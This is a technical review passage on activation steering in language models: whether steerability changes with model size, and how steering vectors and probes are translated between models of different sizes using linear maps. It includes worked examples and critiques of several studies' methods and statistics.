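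A trend in one model family may not hold in another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three related methods in up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Many of the models didn't improve, and some got worse.

### An audit of 17 models

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) studied whether trends like these come from the models or from how researchers measure steering. They steered 17 open-weight models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters.

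The researchers used 24 concepts in pairs, such as Paris and Tokyo or freedom and justice. To get a direction for each concept, they averaged a model's activations on three to eight sentences about it and subtracted the average on ten neutral sentences. They then added this direction to the model's activations on six neutral prompts and measured how its predictions changed.

They first produced a false trend on purpose. They added the raw difference with the same multiplier and at the same relative depth in every model, then measured the probability of the target word's first token. Across five Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B, the effect grew steadily with size, which made steerability look like an ability that emerges in larger models. Three choices together produced this trend.

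The length of the raw difference ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's length across models, with no clear relation to model size. The same multiplier therefore made the edit more than twice as large, relative to the activation, in some models as in others. Wu, Zhao and Chen corrected this by setting the strength as a fraction of the activation's length.

The metric was also a problem, because a change in probability depends on where the probability starts. Suppose an edit multiplies the odds of "Paris" by 7.4 in two models. If the probability starts at 1%, it rises to 7%, but if it starts at 10%, it rises to 45%. An edit that favours all cities would also count as steering towards Paris. The corrected metric is the change in

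$$\log p(\text{target words}) - \log p(\text{control words}),$$

where the control words for Paris are those for Tokyo.

Accuracy gains are also hard to compare between models, because a model that is already nearly perfect can't improve much. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, the edit improved accuracy on one test of everyday reasoning by 4.4 points in Qwen3 30B-A3B, but by only 0.6 in Llama 3.3 70B. The Llama model already answered 98.6% of the questions correctly, so its smaller gain doesn't show that it was harder to steer.

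The last choice was the operating point, meaning the depth of the edit and the size of the push. A concept passed a strict test if its own direction raised the corrected metric, the control's direction lowered it, and random directions had no such effect. At two-thirds of each model's depth, with a push as long as the activation itself, 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25% of concepts passed, from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest. The pass rate therefore appears to fall sharply with model size, the opposite of the earlier trend.

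Wu, Zhao and Chen then chose the layer and strength for each model using some of the concepts and tested on the rest. The shares became 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%. Every model did best at about 80% of its depth, so editing at two-thirds depth had been too early.

With all three corrections, the effect rose by 0.31 per doubling in model size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to +0.73). From 0.6B to 14B, that would add about 1.4 to the effect, which averages about 12 in these models. The upper end of the interval would add 3.3.

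### How much the audit can show

Wu, Zhao and Chen say that correcting any one of the three choices removes the false trend, but their experiments support this only for the metric. They compared raw with normalised strength, and fixed with tuned operating points, but used the corrected metric in all four combinations. With raw strength and a fixed operating point, the slope was +0.22, and its interval (−0.02 to +0.62) only just includes zero, so even the claim about the metric isn't very secure.

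The interval for the main result is also too narrow for a claim about size. It comes from resampling the 24 concepts while keeping the same five models, so it doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of models. The effects were 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1, from the smallest model to the largest. An ordinary regression through these five numbers gives almost the same slope, but its 95% interval runs from about −3.7 to +4.3 per doubling of model size. This comparison therefore cannot rule out that steerability rises or falls considerably with size. Wu, Zhao and Chen describe their result as the absence of a detectable trend, and point out that the Qwen3 models are separate training runs rather than one model at different sizes.

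The other families don't settle the matter. This table gives the average effect in all 17 models, with each model's size in brackets:

| Family | Up to 14B | 24B and above |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 9.4 (0.6B), 17.2 (1.7B), 6.9 (4B), 13.2 (8B), 13.1 (14B) | 4.9 (32B), 7.1 (72B) |
| Llama | 11.0 (1B), 13.1 (3B), 11.0 (8B) | 4.5 (70B) |
| Gemma | 21.0 (9B) | 22.9 (27B) |
| Mistral | 7.0 (8B) | 5.5 (24B) |
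| Phi | 29.4 (3.8B), 17.8 (14B) | – |

Steering had a significant effect at every size. Up to 14B parameters, the effect varied more between model families than with size. Phi 3.5 mini and Qwen3 4B have nearly the same number of parameters, but the effect was four times as large in Phi. Some of these models are base models and others are instruction-tuned, which may explain part of the gap.

Above 14B, the effect was clearly smaller in Llama and Qwen, slightly smaller in Mistral and slightly larger in Gemma. Wu, Zhao and Chen tried only two layers and three strengths for these larger models, compared with three layers and five strengths for the smaller ones. If a large model does best at a strength they skipped, its score is too low. They also ran the large models at reduced numerical precision, though this made little difference in Qwen3 32B (4.3 compared with 4.9). The data therefore don't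 rule out a real decline above 14B.

The strengths tested in the audit's main search (0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4) are also too high for writing fluent text. With a Paris direction at a strength of 0.2, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a fluent story with the Eiffel Tower in it, but at 0.35 it only repeated "Parisian" and "Paris France". The audit therefore compares how far each model's predictions can shift, which may have little to do with how well it can be steered while still writing fluently.

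Reading a concept gave steadier results. Wu, Zhao and Chen trained linear probes to predict a city's latitude and longitude from the activation at its name. In all 17 models, the probes explained 43% to 68% of the variation in these coordinates, and they weren't consistently better in larger models. The results may be stable because the probes don't need a steering strength.

### Do these problems explain the earlier disagreements?

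Differences in units could explain why Ali and colleagues found a decline in Llama 2 while Hao and colleagues found equal peaks in Llama 3. The curve for the 70B Llama 3 model is about three times as wide as the smaller model's, so it would rise less at a single low multiplier, and a test at only that multiplier would make the larger model look harder to steer. Ali and colleagues tried every layer but don't report a search over strengths, so their decline may have the same cause. Readers can't check this from the paper because it doesn't report the length of the activations. Ali and colleagues also studied only refusal, which Hao and colleagues didn't test.

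In Hao and colleagues' results, the 70B model's MMLU score fell more than the smaller model's. This doesn't fit the explanation that a multiplier of 2 is simply a weaker push in the 70B model, because a weaker push should also reduce knowledge less. Coherence and knowledge may respond differently to steering, or the MMLU result may be noise.

The Pythia study made two of the choices that produced the audit's false trend, adding raw differences and measuring the probability of a single target token. However, it searched for the best layer for each concept. Adding a raw difference in means once moves the average activation without the concept to the average with it, so it is a natural unit for studying what happens when a concept changes from absent to present. A fraction of the activation's length is better for comparing how sensitive models are to pushes of the same relative size. Neither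 unit makes pushes equivalent across models in every respect, and Wu, Zhao and Chen acknowledge this limit of their own method.

For OLMo, the most likely problem is the strength of the edits. Deshpande and colleagues used the same ten multipliers for both sizes and edited every layer, so they edited the 32B model in more places because it has more layers. They compared the models across the whole range of multipliers rather than at each model's best setting. The 32B model might have caught up at other strengths. As the multiplier rose, answers from the 7B model mostly got shorter while those from the 32B model got longer, so the two models at least responded differently.

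The best way to settle these disagreements would be to measure both effect and damage across the full range of steering strengths, in every size of one model family, with strength set relative to activation length. The closest existing result is for trained RePS vectors, which scored about 83% as high as prompting in Gemma 2 9B (at the better of two layers) and in both larger Gemma 3 models. This suggests that the vectors' performance relative to prompting does not decline between 9B and 27B.

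### Large models that recover from steering

Large models may also resist steering in a way that the audit couldn't detect, because it measured predictions on short prompts. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* reports that when an edit pushed Llama 3.3 70B away from the user's request, the model sometimes stopped partway through its answer, wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the task while the edit was still active. Smaller Llama and Gemma models rarely did this. A large model could therefore be as easy to steer as a small one for a single word, but harder to keep on the new topic for a whole answer.

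*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post, provides weaker evidence. Its author asked Gemma 3 models of several sizes what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon) and steered them towards "owl". The smaller models gave the wrong answer, but the larger ones became incoherent first. The result is anecdotal, because the steering vector came from a single pair of words and the check for damage was five coding questions. The author suspects that large models store facts more redundantly across their layers. If so, steering a model towards a false fact could get harder with size even if steering its tone doesn't.

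### Repeating a method at a new size

When a method is repeated in a larger or smaller model, the strength of the edit will probably need to change. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, probe directions needed a multiplier more than 20 times smaller in Llama 3.2 3B than in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B, although all three models are small.

The scale of the activations predicts much of this variation. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) found that active autoencoder features in Gemma 3 1B had values about 160 times as large as in GPT-2 or Pythia 70M. A strength that worked in the older models could have no effect in Gemma. Setting the strength in proportion to these values achieved 93% to 99% of the gain from searching for the best strength in each model, across four families. A proportional strength is therefore a good starting point for a search, at least with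 autoencoder features.

The best layer to edit seems to depend more on the type of concept than on the size of the model. Ali and colleagues found that edits to refusal worked best about 40% of the way through Llama 2 models. The behaviours Hao and colleagues tested worked best at layer 15 of 32 (47% of the depth) in Llama 3 8B and layer 29 of 80 (36%) in the 70B model. But the audit's concepts, tested with specific words such as "Paris", worked best at about 80%. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* redirected answers from London to Paris at layer 22 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and layer 13 of 16 in OLMo 2 1B, and had no effect at the middle layer of either model. This fits Arad and colleagues' finding that features that make a model write something tend to be in the last third of the layers.

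It makes sense to start at the relative depth that worked for a similar concept in another model, then try nearby layers. Keeping the same layer number is a mistake when the models differ in depth. Yang and colleagues kept it the same in their two Gemma models to match the settings of three trained methods.

A small model can also help predict which concepts are worth trying in a larger one. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* used the output matrix of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to measure how well each concept could be decoded from the activations. These scores ranked the concepts in a similar order to their steering effects in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.85. Part of this agreement comes from concepts that barely worked in any model, which are also the ones a researcher would most like to rule out with little compute.

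## How a direction is translated from one model into another

Finding a direction from scratch requires labelled texts for each concept in each new model. Translating an existing direction instead requires a map between the two models' activations. A researcher can fit this map on ordinary, unlabelled texts and then use it to translate any number of directions.

### Fitting the map

We run the source model A and the target model B on the same texts and record the activations at one layer of each. This gives pairs of activations, $h_A(x)$ and $h_B(x)$, for each text $x$. We then look for a matrix $M$ and an offset $b$ that predict B's activation from A's:

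$$\min_{M,\,b}\; \sum_x \lVert h_B(x) - M h_A(x) - b\rVert^2 + \rho\,\lVert M\rVert^2.$$

This is ridge regression. The last term penalises large entries in $M$, and $\rho$ sets how heavily. With $\bar h_A$ and $\bar h_B$ for the average activations, the solution is

$$M = C_{BA}\,(C_{AA} + \rho I)^{-1}, \qquad b = \bar h_B - M\bar h_A,$$

where $C_{AA} = \sum_x (h_A - \bar h_A)(h_A - \bar h_A)^\top$ and $C_{BA} = \sum_x (h_B - \bar h_B)(h_A - \bar h_A)^\top$.

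The penalty matters because these maps are large. A map from Llama 3 8B to the 70B model has about 34 million entries, and without a penalty it would fit much of the noise in a few thousand texts. The penalty also shrinks the map along directions in which the source activations hardly vary, so the choice of texts affects which concepts the map can translate.

Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on 12,800 Wikipedia texts and chose $\rho$ based on the error on another 3,200. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* fits its basic map on 5,400 ordinary questions in nine subject areas. *PRISM* (2026) first reduces each model's activations to their main principal components, then fits the ridge regression between those and converts the result back to full activations.

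If the models share a tokenizer, every token of every text gives a pair of activations, one from each model. *VERS* (2026) does this with models from the Qwen3 family. Models from different families usually split text differently, so their tokens don't line up, and researchers can use only the last token of each text. Sadeghi and Becker cut their texts at word boundaries so that the last token belonged to the same word in every model.

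### A steering vector goes forward

A steering vector $\delta$ is a displacement, since it moves an activation from $h_A$ to $h_A + \delta$. To find the matching displacement in B, we map both points and subtract:

$$\big(M(h_A + \delta) + b\big) - \big(Mh_A + b\big) = M\delta.$$

The offset cancels, so the steering vector needs only the matrix. As *PRISM* explains, a direction "has no origin" for the offset to move.

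We can extend the earlier example, in which the first number of an activation tracked text length and the second tracked sentiment. Suppose the target has three numbers per activation and the map is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The difference in means for sentiment was $(0, 1)$, and $M$ maps it to $(0, 2, 1)$, so sentiment affects two of the target model's three numbers.

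Now suppose the full map also has an offset of $(5, 0, 0)$. If we wrongly add it to the steering vector, we get $(5, 2, 1)$, which is 66 degrees away from the correct direction. Most of the edit now changes the first number, which has nothing to do with sentiment. The vector for negative sentiment, $(0, -1)$, becomes $(5, -2, -1)$. The two vectors should point in opposite directions, but they are only 48 degrees apart.

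Bello and colleagues include the offset in their formula for the carried steering vector. If their code does the same, each carried vector contained an extra component unrelated to its concept, and their results may understate how well the map itself works. Chen and colleagues leave the offset out, as do Sadeghi and Becker.

For a difference in means, an equivalent method avoids the mistake automatically. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* maps the source activations of all the labelled texts and then takes the difference in means of the mapped activations. The offset shifts both means equally, so it cancels.

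### A probe goes back through the reverse map

A probe $w$ is a scoring function. It takes an activation of A and returns $w^\top h_A$. To use it in B, we need a rule that gives B's activations the same scores, and for this we need a map from B to A:

$$h_A \approx N h_B + c.$$

Substituting this into the score gives

$$w^\top h_A \approx w^\top N h_B + w^\top c = (N^\top w)^\top h_B + w^\top c.$$

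The carried probe is therefore $N^\top w$, the source probe multiplied by the transpose of the reverse map. The constant $w^\top c$ shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect the ranking of texts, but it matters if the probe uses a fixed cutoff.

In the example, one possible reverse map is

$$N = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The best probe for sentiment was $(-1, 2)$, and $N^\top$ maps it to $(-1, 1, 0)$. The original probe scores the source activation $(2, 3)$ at $-2 + 6 = 4$. The translated probe gives the matching target activation (without the offset), $(2, 6, 5)$, the same score, $-2 + 6 + 0 = 4$.

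If we instead send the probe forward like a steering vector, we get $M(-1, 2)^\top = (-1, 4, 1)^\top$. Its score for a mapped activation is

$$-h_1 + 4(2h_2) + (h_1 + h_2) = 9h_2,$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the source's two numbers. The correction for text length has disappeared, and the probe now reads only the second number. In the earlier example, this lowers the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.79.

Sadeghi and Becker measured the effect of this mistake. Probes carried into Gemma 3 12B with the correct rule kept 86–91% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probes, while those carried with the steering rule kept between −10% and 17%. Steering vectors from Gemma had 62–81% of the native effect with the correct rule and between −13% and 7% with the probe rule. The mistake did less harm in pairs where Gemma wasn't the target. Probes carried with the steering rule still kept 62–87% in those pairs,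 so someone who tested only one of them could easily miss the error.

The two rules give the same result if the map is a pure rotation, because rotations leave scores unchanged. If $Q^\top Q = I$, then $(Qw)^\top(Qh_A) = w^\top h_A$. The best rotation is $Q = UV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ come from the singular value decomposition $C_{BA} = USV^\top$. This is called the orthogonal Procrustes map. (If the models differ in width, it also embeds the smaller space in the larger one or projects the larger onto the smaller.)

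A rotation can't stretch one direction more than another, so it usually fits worse than ridge regression on the texts used for fitting. But in Sadeghi and Becker's tests, it carried probes about as well as the reverse ridge map in 10 of 12 cases. They didn't use it for steering. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits a rotation to concept vectors instead of activations. It matches the two models' vectors for one set of concepts, then uses the rotation to carry over vectors for other concepts. This requires the target model's own vectors for the first set.

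### Edits that read and write

Some edits need both maps. For example, to transfer a sparse autoencoder from one model to another, Chen and colleagues translate its encoder vectors with the reverse map and its decoder vectors with the forward map.

The same reasoning applies to ablation, in which we measure a component and then subtract it. In the example, ablating $(0, 1)$ in the source turns $(2, 3)$ into $(2, 0)$, and $M$ maps this to $(2, 0, 2)$. To get the same result in the target, we measure sentiment with the carried probe $N^\top(0, 1)^\top = (0, 0.5, 0)^\top$, which gives 3 for the target activation $(2, 6, 5)$. Subtracting 3 times the carried steering vector $(0, 2, 1)$ then gives $(2, 0, 2)$, which matches the mapped source activation.

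Plain ablation along $(0, 2, 1)$ gives $(2, -0.8, 1.6)$ instead. This removes the sentiment but also changes part of what came from text length. LEACE already has separate vectors for measuring and subtracting, so it should be easier to carry correctly. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* uses the simpler method, projecting out the carried steering direction.

### Setting the strength

The ridge penalty shrinks some directions more than others, so the length of the translated vector $M\delta$ isn't a reliable guide to how strong the edit should be. Researchers therefore scale the vector to length 1 and choose the edit's strength in the target model.

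Several ways of setting the strength of a carried direction still need information about the concept in the target model. Chen and colleagues steer the output language by clamping the component along the vector to its average on texts in that language, measured in the target. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* sets the strength as a multiple of the target's median activation length. For refusal, it uses the smallest of five multiples at which the target's own direction makes it refuse half of a set of harmless prompts. This allows a fair comparison between native and carried directions, but someone who needs to carry a direction won't have the native one. *VERS* doesn't need the native direction because it tunes the strength of the carried one on development data.

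So translation removes the need for labelled texts to find the direction, but someone still has to check the output at several strengths.

### What happens when the widths differ

The outputs of a matrix with $d_A$ columns span at most $d_A$ dimensions. Gemma 2 2B has a width of 2,304 and Gemma 2 9B has a width of 3,584, so all steering vectors carried from the 2B model to the 9B model lie in a subspace with at most 2,304 dimensions. That leaves at least 1,280 dimensions of the larger model outside the subspace. In the example, the third number of every carried vector equals the first plus half the second. If the target's own direction for a concept were $(0, 0, 1)$, the closest vector we could carry over would have a cosine of only 0.75 with it.

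Even with this limit, a random direction in the 9B model would typically have a cosine of about $\sqrt{2304/3584} = 0.80$ with the nearest direction in a 2304-dimensional subspace. For translation from Llama 3 8B to the 70B model, the figure is 0.71. The direction for a concept that both models represent should have a higher cosine. A more serious problem arises when the larger model represents a concept that the smaller one doesn't, because there is then no direction to translate.

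A map down to a smaller model has to discard dimensions. The reverse map $N$ ignores the third number, so it sends the steering vector $(0, 0, 1)$ to $(0, 0)$. A different reverse map could discard a different direction, but any linear map from three numbers to two loses at least one. In a real model, a vector will rarely vanish completely, but the part that survives may be small and mostly irrelevant. Rescaling that part to length 1 would produce a full-strength steering vector that points in the wrong direction, so it helps to check first how much the map has shortened the vector.

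Chen and colleagues trained the upward and downward maps together, with a penalty that encourages each to undo the other, and measured how much a round trip through both maps raises a model's loss on web text. Sending Gemma 2 2B's activations up to the 9B model's space and back raised its loss only from 2.52 to 2.53. Sending the 9B model's activations down and back up raised its loss by 13%, from 2.36 to 2.66. In GPT-2 Medium, the same trip through GPT-2 Small raised the loss by only 1.4%. Most of the information the larger models use to predict text therefore fits into the smaller space, but a specific concept could still be lost.

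### Matching the layers

A map connects one layer of the source to one layer of the target, and models of different depths have no obvious pairing. The most common rule is to match relative depth. With $L_A$ and $L_B$ for the numbers of layers, target layer $l_B$ pairs with source layer

$$l_A = \left\lfloor \frac{L_A}{L_B}\, l_B \right\rfloor.$$

If layers are matched by relative depth, layer 40 of 80 in Llama 3 70B pairs with layer 16 of 32 in the 8B model. If they are matched by distance from the last layer, layer 16 of the 8B model pairs with layer 64 of the 70B model instead.

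Researchers can also match layers by comparing their activations. Chen and colleagues fix a layer in the smaller model and choose the layer in the larger one whose activations correlate best with it, using SVCCA, which drops low-variance directions before measuring the correlation. This matched layer 20 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B with layer 33 of 42 in the 9B model, which is almost the same relative depth. In Pythia, however, it matched layer 3 of 6 with layer 4 of 12, which is halfway through the smaller model but only a third of the way through the larger one.

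Bello and colleagues recommend pairing layers at similar relative depths, but their maps between the same two Gemma models use layer 20 in both, which is 77% of the way through one and 48% through the other. For refusal, they first looked for layers where steering worked in each model, then fitted a map between them. This is sensible because a good match is of little use if edits at that layer have no effect. It also explains why the paired layers need not be at similar relative depths.

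A layer in one model may correspond best to several layers in another. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, trained a network to predict each target layer from a weighted mix of all source layers, for 42 pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each target layer drew on a band of neighbouring source layers. On one test of how well mapped activations match the target's, the mix scored 0.81 when mapping from smaller to bigger models, compared with 0.69 for the relative-depth rule. Restricting the mix to one source layer made the results worse on every such test.

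But the mix depends on the input, and the network has a nonlinear part, so there is no fixed matrix $M$ to apply to a steering vector. Sudakov and colleagues therefore map activations into the space of the model that already has the probe or steering vector, and apply the probe or vector there. A plain map between two layers is more convenient for translating a direction once and reusing it, even if it fits less well.

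### Why a linear map might exist

Bello and colleagues hypothesise that if two models share a tokenizer and training data, an affine map can approximately convert the activations at some layer of one model into those at some layer of the other. That is, $h_B(x) \approx Mh_A(x) + b$ for all inputs $x$ like those in the training data. They call this the linear representation transferability hypothesis.

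Their argument starts from the idea that models trained on the same data with the same tokenizer pick up the same patterns, such as which words occur together. There is then a shared feature space, in which a single vector $z(x)$ describes each text for both models. The next premise is the linear representation hypothesis, by which each activation is a linear function of the features:

$$h_A = P_A z + b_A, \qquad h_B = P_B z + b_B.$$

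The last stated premise is that the same features are active, with the same strength, at the two layers. Otherwise the two equations would contain different vectors $z$. We can then solve the first equation for $z$ and substitute it into the second, which gives

$$M = P_B P_A^{+}, \qquad b = b_B - M b_A,$$

where $P_A^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $P_A$.

However, Bello and colleagues assume that the shared space has more dimensions than either model, so $P_A$ discards some of $z$, and no inverse can restore it. The map is therefore exact only if B doesn't use anything that A discards. If B does, the map can only approximate the missing part from features that tend to occur with it. This problem is presumably more likely with a small source model than a large one.

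The premises about data and tokenizers seem stricter than necessary. Sadeghi and Becker fitted maps between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, which differ in both, and the maps still explained 48–70% of the variance in the target model's activations on new neutral texts. Perhaps models learn similar features from any large collection of human text. But these maps are rough approximations, and the hypothesis doesn't include a threshold for how accurate a map has to be.

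The weakest premise is that the same features are active. It seems to fail even within the Llama 2 family. The truth directions for Marks and Tegmark's "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite in the 13B model but not in the 70B one. If the 13B directions are exactly opposite, say $v$ and $-v$, a linear map $M$ sends them to $Mv$ and $-Mv$, so it can't turn both into the same direction. A different layer of the 13B model might still match, since the hypothesis requires only one suitable pair of layers.

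Bello and colleagues also tested directly whether the models share a feature space. They trained a linear map to predict the decoder vectors of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B from those of one for Gemma 2 9B, each with 16,384 features. The total error was about 114, far below the error for random matrices. They consider this strong evidence of a shared space.

But unrelated dictionaries would probably give almost the same error. If each decoder vector has length 1, as is usual, the 2B dictionary has a norm of $\sqrt{16384} = 128$. Each of the 9B model's vectors has 3,584 numbers, so a fit to 16,384 unrelated rows would explain about $3584/16384 = 22\%$ of the squared norm by chance, leaving an error of $128 \times \sqrt{0.78} \approx 113$. The random matrices may have had a larger error only because their entries were larger. Also, feature 17 in one dictionary doesn't correspond to feature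 17 in the other, so this test would probably fail even if the models did share a feature space.

Chen and colleagues ran text through the first layers of a small model, used a linear map to convert the activations into a larger model's, and ran the larger model's remaining layers on the result. From GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Medium, the loss was 3.08, almost the same as that of the small model alone (3.07). From Gemma 2 2B to 9B, it was 3.28, well above the loss of either model alone (2.52 and 2.36). A linear map can therefore preserve nearly everything the small model has computed in one model family but lose a good deal of it in another.

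### When no map is needed

If post-training changes a base model's weights only a little, the axes of the residual stream stay roughly the same, so a vector from the base model can work unchanged in the instruction-tuned version, and vice versa.

In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) tested whether vectors from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B also work in the base versions. The researchers computed vectors for format instructions, such as answering in JSON or in lowercase, by subtracting the average activation on plain requests from the average on the same requests with the instruction added. The vectors from the instruction-tuned versions improved how well both base models followed these instructions.

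At the 2B size, vectors from the instruction-tuned model worked better in the base model than the base model's own, whether or not the prompt contained the instruction. Stolfo and colleagues had expected something like this, because a model trained to follow instructions may represent them more clearly. If a base model mostly ignores an instruction, there is less difference to measure between prompts with and without it. The 9B base model's answers also got shorter as the researchers more strongly applied a vector for short answers from the tuned model.

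They tested only one model family, and only transfer from the tuned version to the base version. Transfer from base to tuned may be harder, since Macocco and colleagues could barely insert concepts into instruction-tuned models even with vectors taken from those same models. Heavier post-training could also move the axes further. If a vector fails without a map, a map is easy to fit, because the two versions share a tokenizer and every token of any text provides a pair of activations, one from each version.

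## From smaller to larger models

Researchers have transferred directions from smaller models to larger ones, including directions for personality traits, output languages, shorter reasoning and safer tool use. The transferred directions often work, but it is harder to tell whether they work as well as directions found in the larger model itself, because some of the studies use comparisons that a poor direction could also pass.

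### Multiple-choice behaviours

Bello and colleagues carried vectors for 13 traits, such as narcissism and openness, from Gemma 2 2B to the 9B model. They found each vector by contrastive activation addition and fitted the map between the models on ten million tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. They steered the 9B model once with its own vector and once with the carried one. For every multiple-choice question, they measured how strongly the steered model preferred the answer that showed the trait, as a difference in logits (log-probabilities before normalisation).

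Across questions, the preferences produced by the carried and native vectors had an average correlation of between 0.73 and 0.98, depending on the trait. Bello and colleagues conclude that the carried vectors are about as effective as native ones. But correlation ignores constant shifts, and steering may shift most preferences by a similar amount. Suppose the unsteered preferences on three questions are −1, 0 and 2, and the native vector raises them to 2, 3 and 5. A carried vector that does nothing would leave them at −1, 0 and 2, and the correlation between the two sets would still be exactly 1.

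They also report the average squared gap between the two sets of preferences, which does depend on such shifts and corresponds to a typical gap of 0.07 to 0.3 logits. This would be good evidence if the native vectors moved the preferences by several logits, but weak evidence if they moved them by 0.3. The results table doesn't include the size of these movements.

Bello and colleagues fitted a map between the instruction-tuned versions of the two models on a mixture of the Pile and chat logs, then used it to carry a refusal vector from one model to the other. They report that carried and native vectors had the same effect, including when the vector came from the 9B model. However, each point on their curves averages only 15 answers, so its standard error can be 13 percentage points, and the test could easily miss a difference of 30 points.

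In a smaller experiment, they mapped the activity of the 2B model's autoencoder features directly to the 9B model's activations. This worked better than the ordinary map for steering the 9B model to write in capitals, mention dogs or write in French. They had expected this, because recovering the features from an activation loses information.

In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fit a map between two models without running any text through them. A model scores each possible next token by comparing its final activation with that token's output embedding. Models in one family share a vocabulary, so every token has an output embedding in both models. The researchers fit the map to 100,000 of these pairs of embeddings by least squares.

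Surprisingly, a map fitted at the output works for vectors in the middle layers. The proposed explanation is that the residual stream is additive. Adding a token's output embedding to the final activation makes that token more likely, and adding it at an earlier layer can still have some of this effect. The method should therefore suit concepts that make particular words more likely.

Vectors for seven behaviours, including corrigibility and sycophancy, were transferred from Llama 3 1B and 3B to the 8B model. In most cases, changing a transferred vector's strength had much the same effect as changing the strength of a native vector, meaning one computed in the 8B model itself. Transferred vectors were also used to reduce toxicity in four sizes of GPT-2, on 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. Most did about as well as native ones.

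Lee and colleagues show these comparisons only in charts and don't include a random vector as a control, so we can't calculate a recovery. The method may also fail in other model families. The relative positions of the output embeddings were similar across sizes in Llama 3 and GPT-2 but much less so in Gemma 2, where they didn't test steering.

### When the map already contains the answer

*Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same seven behaviours, along with harmfulness, fairness, happiness and fear. Most of the tests were between models of similar size (Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B). Vectors carried over from another model worked as well as the target model's own, and often slightly better.

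But the way they fitted the maps makes this result almost inevitable for the seven behaviours. For each concept, they fitted a separate map on that concept's own labelled texts, without a ridge penalty. They had at most about 2,000 texts per behaviour, while an activation in these models has at least 3,584 numbers. With fewer texts than numbers, least squares can normally fit every target activation exactly, so that $Mh_A(x) = h_B(x)$ for each text. The class averages then match too, which gives

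$$M\,\Delta\mu_A = \Delta\mu_B.$$

The map has then memorised the target model's activations on the labelled texts, so the difference in means it carries over matches the one computed directly in the target model, apart from rounding.

Huang and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which they fitted the map on texts about a different concept from the one the vector represents. Most vectors for the seven behaviours still had the intended effect, but the fear vectors lost most of theirs. On a scale from 0 to 10, native vectors raised the fear in the answers by an average of 3.0 points, vectors carried over with a map fitted on fear texts by 3.8, and vectors carried over with a map fitted on unrelated texts by 0.4.

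On two-choice questions, an edit that breaks the model can look like one that works. In Qwen2 7B, the native vector for cooperating with other AI systems raised the probability of the matching answer from 9% to 11%. The control vectors, sent through a random map, raised it to about 50%. The random edit probably broke the model, since a broken model chooses between the two answers at random.

Huang and colleagues transferred vectors from Qwen2 0.5B to the three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The harmfulness vector had a stronger effect in Qwen2 7B than in the 0.5B model it came from, which they read as evidence that weak models can be used to steer strong ones. But they again fitted the map on the concept's own texts, which were few enough to fit exactly. The transferred vector is therefore a combination of differences between the 7B model's own activations, and the 0.5B model may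 have contributed little.

The effects on the seven behaviours grew with steering strength, but the charts for this experiment don't include native vectors. The paper therefore gives some support for transfer between models of similar size and very little for transfer from small models to large ones.

### Languages, formats and features

Chen and colleagues give a clearer comparison, because they count how often a steered model answers in the intended language. They computed vectors for switching from English to 20 other European languages in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and fitted the map on ordinary web text. The 163 test prompts were in English and didn't ask for another language. Without steering, at most 1% of the answers were in the target language. The table shows the results for eight of the languages:

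| Language | 2B, native vector | 9B, native vector | 9B, vector carried from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 9% | 69% |
| Italian | 69% | 7% | 56% |
| Swedish | 69% | 79% | 31% |
| Danish | 42% | 65% | 14% |
| Czech | 42% | 55% | 0% |
| Greek | 85% | 87% | 4% |

Common languages generally carried over better than rare ones, presumably because the map's training text contained more of them. The German vector carried over almost perfectly, while the Greek vector failed almost completely. The Greek vector worked well in the 2B model, and the 9B model had a good Greek direction of its own, so the failure must have come from the map.

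The native vectors for French and Italian may have failed for a technical reason, which would make the carried vectors look better by comparison. In the 9B model, native vectors scored 9% or less for nine languages whose codes (fr, hu, it, lt, lv, nl, pl, pt and ro) are consecutive in the alphabetical list. Vectors for the same languages scored between 23% and 83% in the 2B model. A fault in one batch of runs seems more likely than a real weakness in languages that are alphabetical neighbors. For the other 11 languages, the native vectors averaged 54% and the carried ones 18%, about a third as high.

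Format instructions, such as writing in lowercase, carried over less well. Chen and colleagues fitted another map between the instruction-tuned versions of the two models. No vector carried over from the 2B model worked better than the 9B model's own vector, and most had weak effects. They suspect that the chat markers in the prompts caused this. They computed the vectors at the last token of the prompt, where the activation depends on those markers, but fitted the map on web text without any markers. Some instructions also had only about ten pairs of examples, so the vectors were noisy even before the map added errors.

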